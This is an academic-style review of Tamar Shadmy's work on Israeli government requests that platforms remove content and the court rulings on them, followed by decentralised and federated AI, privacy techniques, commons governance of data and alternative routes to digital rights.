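Keller has no serious doubt that platforms remove lawful posts at the Unit's request. Assuming ten posts per report, she estimates that the Unit flagged some 196,000 posts in 2019 and that platforms refused to remove roughly 20,000 of them, presumably because they thought the posts were legal. Ten now looks low, since the leaked requests contained 15 links on average. The refusals suggest that the Unit makes mistakes, but because those posts stayed online, they don't show how many lawful posts were removed.

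She is also more sympathetic to the court than Shadmy and Shany are. She would have preferred it to base its decision only on the lack of evidence, which is close to what Hayut wanted. She raises a practical problem that their article barely discusses. If the law required a judge to approve each removal, Keller's estimate implies that judges would have to make more than 500 decisions a day, every day of the year, and posts that might inspire a stabbing would stay up in the meantime. A statute could clarify the Unit's powers without solving this problem. Telling users that the state had requested a removal would be far easier than holding a hearing for each post, and it would address Shadmy and Shany's complaint about hidden evidence.

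### Bills and rulings since 2021

Israeli politicians have returned to the idea of legislation. The Knesset's *Prevention of Offences through Publication on the Internet (Removal of Content)* (2024), a private members' bill sponsored by both government and opposition members, would give removals a statutory basis by creating a formal order for removing content. In November 2025 a separate bill, introduced under the direction of the national security minister, Itamar Ben Gvir, proposed letting police investigate alleged incitement without the State Attorney's oversight, according to the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh.

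Shadmy and Shany ended their article with the hope that a future petition might succeed. A ruling on cryptocurrency has made that harder. Israeli police investigating a large fraud had asked Tether, a foreign company that issues a digital currency pegged to the dollar, to freeze a wallet that came to hold more than $10 million. In March 2026 the Central District Court of Lod cancelled the freezing order in *Artyom Nadorenko v. State of Israel*. The court distinguished *Adalah*, reasoning that freezing a wallet harms a real owner's property, and wrote that "necessity does not confer authority".

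Justice Stein, who had joined Melcer's opinion in 2021, reversed that decision in May, sitting alone in Israel's Supreme Court in *State of Israel v. Artyom Nadurenko* (2026). He relied on the jurist Hohfeld, whose scheme also helps explain Shadmy's account of Facebook's rights. He reasoned that the police were at liberty to ask and Tether to agree, so nobody's legal rights had changed. "Without coercion, there is no harm," Stein wrote, and he read *Adalah* the same way. He accepted that some platforms had obviously removed posts to stay on good terms with Israel, but he did not regard that as coercion.

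This goes further than Melcer, who had treated the platforms' independence as an open question of fact and urged "extreme caution" wherever a request might violate someone's rights. Stein also describes what the Unit had platforms remove as "anti-Israeli content", a much wider category than the apparent crimes in Melcer's opinion. A future petitioner could still argue that the cases differ, because Stein stressed that Tether does not operate in Israel and so the police could not threaten it with regulation, whereas Melcer had thought the government might well be able to threaten Facebook that way.

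## Decentralised AI and digital rights beyond human rights law

In March 2024, four months after *Power to the Users* appeared, Shadmy published *Reimagining Decentralized AI* with Katrina Ligett, a computer scientist at the Hebrew University who works on data privacy. The eight-page conceptual paper is about training AI models without concentrating data and power in one company. It judges today's systems by the aspirations of early research on decentralising machine learning.

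Decentralised machine learning means training a model without gathering all the data, or all the control, in one place. The two are separate, since a company can leave the data where they are and still keep control.

### How federated learning works

In federated learning, devices or institutions train a model on their own data and send only model updates to a coordinator. Google introduced the method in 2017. In *AI transparency without exposure*, Kolpakov gives predictive text on Android phones as the familiar example and says hospitals and banks have begun experimenting with the method.

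*Federated Learning*, a technical primer, describes training as a series of rounds. The coordinator picks a type of model and sets starting values for its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It then sends the model to randomly selected participants, with instructions such as how many training steps to take. Each of them trains the model on its own data and reports the new parameter values. The coordinator averages these values and starts another round.

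Take two clinics that train a model to predict which patients will miss their appointments. One has 100 records and the other has 300. After a round of local training, the small clinic's value for one parameter is 0.2 and the large clinic's is 0.6. The coordinator weights each value by the number of records behind it:

(100 × 0.2 + 300 × 0.6) / 400 = 0.5

An unweighted average would give 0.4, but the large clinic's value is based on three times as many records. Neither clinic has sent anyone a patient's file. A real system does the same for millions of parameters over many rounds.

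If the coordinator is a software company, it still chooses the model and its purpose. The clinics may have wanted to know which patients to phone with a reminder, but unless their contract forbids it, the company could sell the finished model to an insurer that wants to charge unreliable patients more.

### What Shadmy and Ligett hoped for

Shadmy and Ligett examine how far decentralised designs can provide privacy and "human agency" for end users, and competition and collaboration among companies and civic bodies. They find both potential and limitations, and discuss the legal and technological developments that such systems need to realise their "liberating potential". That is a much higher standard than keeping records safe, since a company could run the clinics' system with perfect security and still not meet it.

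Of the hopes for decentralised AI, privacy is the closest to the technology's original purpose. Google's researchers presented federated learning as a way to collect less data, and it removes the central store of records that a thief could copy. But the model updates that participants send can still leak data, and computer scientists have reconstructed training images from them.

One fix hides each clinic's report from the coordinator. The two clinics agree on a secret random number, say 50. The small clinic multiplies its value by its number of records to get 20, adds 50 and sends 70. The large clinic does the same multiplication to get 180, subtracts 50 and sends 130. The coordinator adds the messages, divides the total of 200 by 400 and gets the same 0.5 without learning either clinic's value. But with only two clinics, the large one can subtract its own 180 from the total to find what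 the small one reported, so the method needs many participants. Another fix, differential privacy, adds random noise so that the result looks nearly the same whether or not the training included any one patient. The noise also makes the model less accurate.

Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian (2024) argue in *You Still See Me* that federated learning can help firms escape accountability and gather more data, a problem that better mathematics cannot solve. Data protection law mostly applies to the processing of personal data, so a company that never receives the files can argue that much of the law does not apply to it, even though it learns from records that no hospital would have handed over. They also point out that a model affects people who were never in its training data. Someone who has never visited either clinic may lose a slot because the model rates people like her as unreliable. According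 to the programme of the Privacy Law Scholars Conference (2024), Yew and her co-authors presented this work in Washington the day before Shadmy and Ligett discussed their own work there, titled "Reimagining AI Decentralization".

That objection also bears on agency. A patient can refuse to let her clinic use her record, but her choice does not stop the model from making predictions about her from the records of similar patients. Economists call such side effects data externalities. In *Individual property rights or collective democratic governance?*, Kasy argues that because of these externalities, individual privacy protection and collective governance of data are different remedies, and that the people the data describe have reason to want collective governance. This fits Shadmy's earlier proposal for organisations of users, since a patient cannot bargain alone over what a model is for.

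Engineers can also remove the coordinator. In peer-to-peer learning, each participant both trains the model and combines the others' updates, so nobody has to trust a single server. This requires more computing and communication, and the participants may have trouble agreeing on one model. Somebody still has to write the software they all run. A change of network design alone seems unlikely to give patients much agency.

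### Which hopes have advanced

Collaboration has probably come furthest. *Can Federated Learning Solve AI's Data Privacy Problem?* describes the purpose of federated learning as breaking open "data silos", collections that their owners cannot or will not share. Healthcare providers could use it to develop drugs from patient data, and researchers in different countries could train a model without sending data across borders. Federated consortia now exist, though Kolpakov still describes hospitals and banks as "experimenting".

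Competition has done worse, because decentralising the data does little for a small firm that cannot afford the processors. *Federated Learning is a Lens towards a Democratized Future*, a position paper from 2026, concedes that the growing demand for computing power encourages consolidation among larger players, but argues that the original idea of cooperation, privacy and decentralisation is still relevant and can inspire other ways of organising the field. Decentralised training has also made technical progress. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a language model with 10 billion parameters on machines spread over three continents. But the contributors supplied clusters of expensive processors, so this was not yet a system in which anyone with a laptop could take part.

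Users may not care enough to switch, either. *Re-decentralization in Machine Learning* (2026), a seminar abstract, states that the largest cloud platforms still outperform decentralised systems on usability, availability and resilience, which most users put first. Centralised systems may do worse on privacy and environmental sustainability, but these seem to have had little influence so far on what people adopt. If so, people will not switch to a decentralised product just because it protects their rights better, and Shadmy and Ligett were right to ask for legal as well as technical changes.

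Some projects instead pay people in crypto tokens for contributing data or computing power. In *AI-Based Crypto Tokens*, Mafrur (2025) reviewed the leading projects to see whether they offer anything beyond centralised AI services, and he asks in the subtitle whether decentralised AI is an "illusion". Tokens are a problematic route to agency because, if votes are allocated by token holdings, the richest holder can outvote everyone else.

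The law has moved slowly. *Can Federated Learning Solve AI's Data Privacy Problem?* reports a "dearth" of writing on the subject by lawyers, which is one reason a paper by a lawyer and a computer scientist was useful. *Counterweights and Complementarities* (2026), which favours decentralised AI built on blockchains, still lists privacy, accountability and liability as matters that need a regulatory framework. In the clinics' case, liability would be the difficult issue. If the model wrongly marks a sick man as unreliable and he misses treatment, the small clinic can blame the large clinic's data, and both can blame the company.

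The most developed ideas about control come from the study of shared resources. The political economist Elinor Ostrom found fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed for generations without a private owner or a government in charge. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies her eight principles for lasting institutions to AI. It covers data trusts, in which a trustee must manage pooled data in the interests of the people the data describe, and data cooperatives, which their members own. It also covers federated consortia and public computing programmes such as Europe's EuroHPC.

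Ostrom's principle of collective choice directly addresses the coordinator's power by requiring that most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. Garrido-Merchán sees this as the sharpest difference between a commons and either a firm, whose owners set the rules, or a regulator, which works by statute. The clinics would vote on the model's purpose, and perhaps patients would too. Other principles would require the consortium to define who belongs, check what members contribute and penalise violations in proportion to their seriousness. A clinic that sends careless updates but still receives the finished model is a free-rider, like a farmer who uses an irrigation channel without helping to clear it.

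Besides free-riding, Garrido-Merchán names as obstacles the shortage of computing power and "openwashing", which means advertising a system as open when it is not. Openwashing seems the more likely danger for federated learning, because "your data never leave your phone" can be true of a system in which users decide nothing.

### Rights by other routes

Shadmy's project at the Hebrew University widens the question from one technology to any arrangement that could serve the same purpose as a digital right without human rights law. The project is part of Yuval Shany's wider programme, most of which concerns rights in the usual sense. CORDIS, the European Union's database of funded research, describes three "generations" of these rights: existing rights adapted to the internet, such as online privacy; new rights, such as access to the internet; and new holders of rights and duties, including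 virtual persons and platforms with quasi-sovereign power.

At a workshop in London, Shany explained how digital rights can be read into existing human rights treaties and the limits of that interpretation, according to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Shadmy's study looks beyond treaties. The Federmann Cyber Security Center says it covers technological design, private ordering, corporate governance, investment practices and ethical mechanisms.

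End-to-end encryption protects privacy through design. It prevents a messaging company from reading its users' messages, whether or not a court hears a case. But *The Promise and Peril of Human Rights Technology* points out that design decisions reflect values somebody already held. The company can also change the design in the next update.

Through private ordering, meaning rules that private parties make and enforce, a company can give privacy to a billion people, but it can also shape the rules to suit itself. Since 2021 Apple has required apps on its phones to ask permission before they track a user across other companies' apps and websites. No legislature passed that rule, and it reached users around the world at once. But in 2025 the French competition authority fined Apple €150 million over the way it applied the rule, finding that this had hurt smaller publishers in particular.

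Regulation through corporate governance changes who makes a company's decisions or what its directors must consider. In *Global Digital Governance Through the Back Door of Corporate Regulation*, Fischman Afori recommends this indirect approach because lawmakers hesitate to intervene directly in private business and competition law has limits. For example, a rule might make directors responsible for checking a recommendation system before its launch. Shadmy's plan to give users a voice inside platforms also works through corporate governance.

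Investors can press a company by voting their shares or by selling them. In 2019 Amazon's shareholders voted on a proposal to stop selling facial recognition to governments unless the board found that the technology did not contribute to rights violations. The proposal won about 2 per cent of the vote. Investors can act quickly and across borders, but they have no particular reason to care about people who own no shares.

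Ethical mechanisms include codes, review committees and advisory boards. Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in March 2019 and dissolved it little more than a week later, after employees protested against one of the members. Garrido-Merchán cites the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt, who argues that principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI. Medical ethics works partly because doctors share an aim, owe duties to their patients and answer to a profession, and AI developers have no equivalent.

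Shadmy says she aims to map these routes and examine their "pros and cons" and how they interact with human rights law. The interaction may matter more than the merits of any single route. Encryption is safer where the law forbids governments to ban it, and an ethics board is harder to dissolve if a statute requires one. She also calls the arrangements "extra-legal", which is a little odd, since company law creates boards of directors and contract law makes Apple's rules binding on developers. She had also argued in her 2021 chapter that corporate social responsibility was a new form of legal norm. Perhaps she only means that the arrangements lie outside human rights law, but a user who wants to enforce one will need to know which law, if any, applies to it.

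The programme's workshop "Digital Human Rights Beyond the State", held in London in January 2024, covered several of the same difficulties. Its published summary does not attribute points to speakers. Participants discussed who represents society when companies and officials write the rules, and how users could become active participants rather than "data subjects". They considered borrowing from labour arrangements, as Shadmy had done in *Power to the Users*. They also shared Griffin's worry about collective problems, such as polarisation, where no single person can point to a violation. Such problems are probably the best argument for looking beyond human rights law.

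### AI auditing and regulation

AI auditing is one of Shadmy's stated research subjects, but her listed publications do not yet include a work devoted to it. The paper with Ligett is her only entry in *Publications*, the list kept by the Hebrew University of Jerusalem programme, which runs into 2026. Colleagues have addressed some regulatory questions. In 2025, for instance, Amir Cahane and Michael Sierra wrote about Israel's early "regulatory sandboxes" for AI, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision.

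Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, draw on financial auditing to argue that governments should require audits of AI systems by professional auditors. The comparison is only partly helpful, because an accountant can check a company's books against its bank statements, while an auditor of the clinics' model would have no central records to check. She could test the finished model on invented patients to see whether it treats some groups worse. To find out why, she would probably need to see the clinics' files, which federated learning was meant to keep private.
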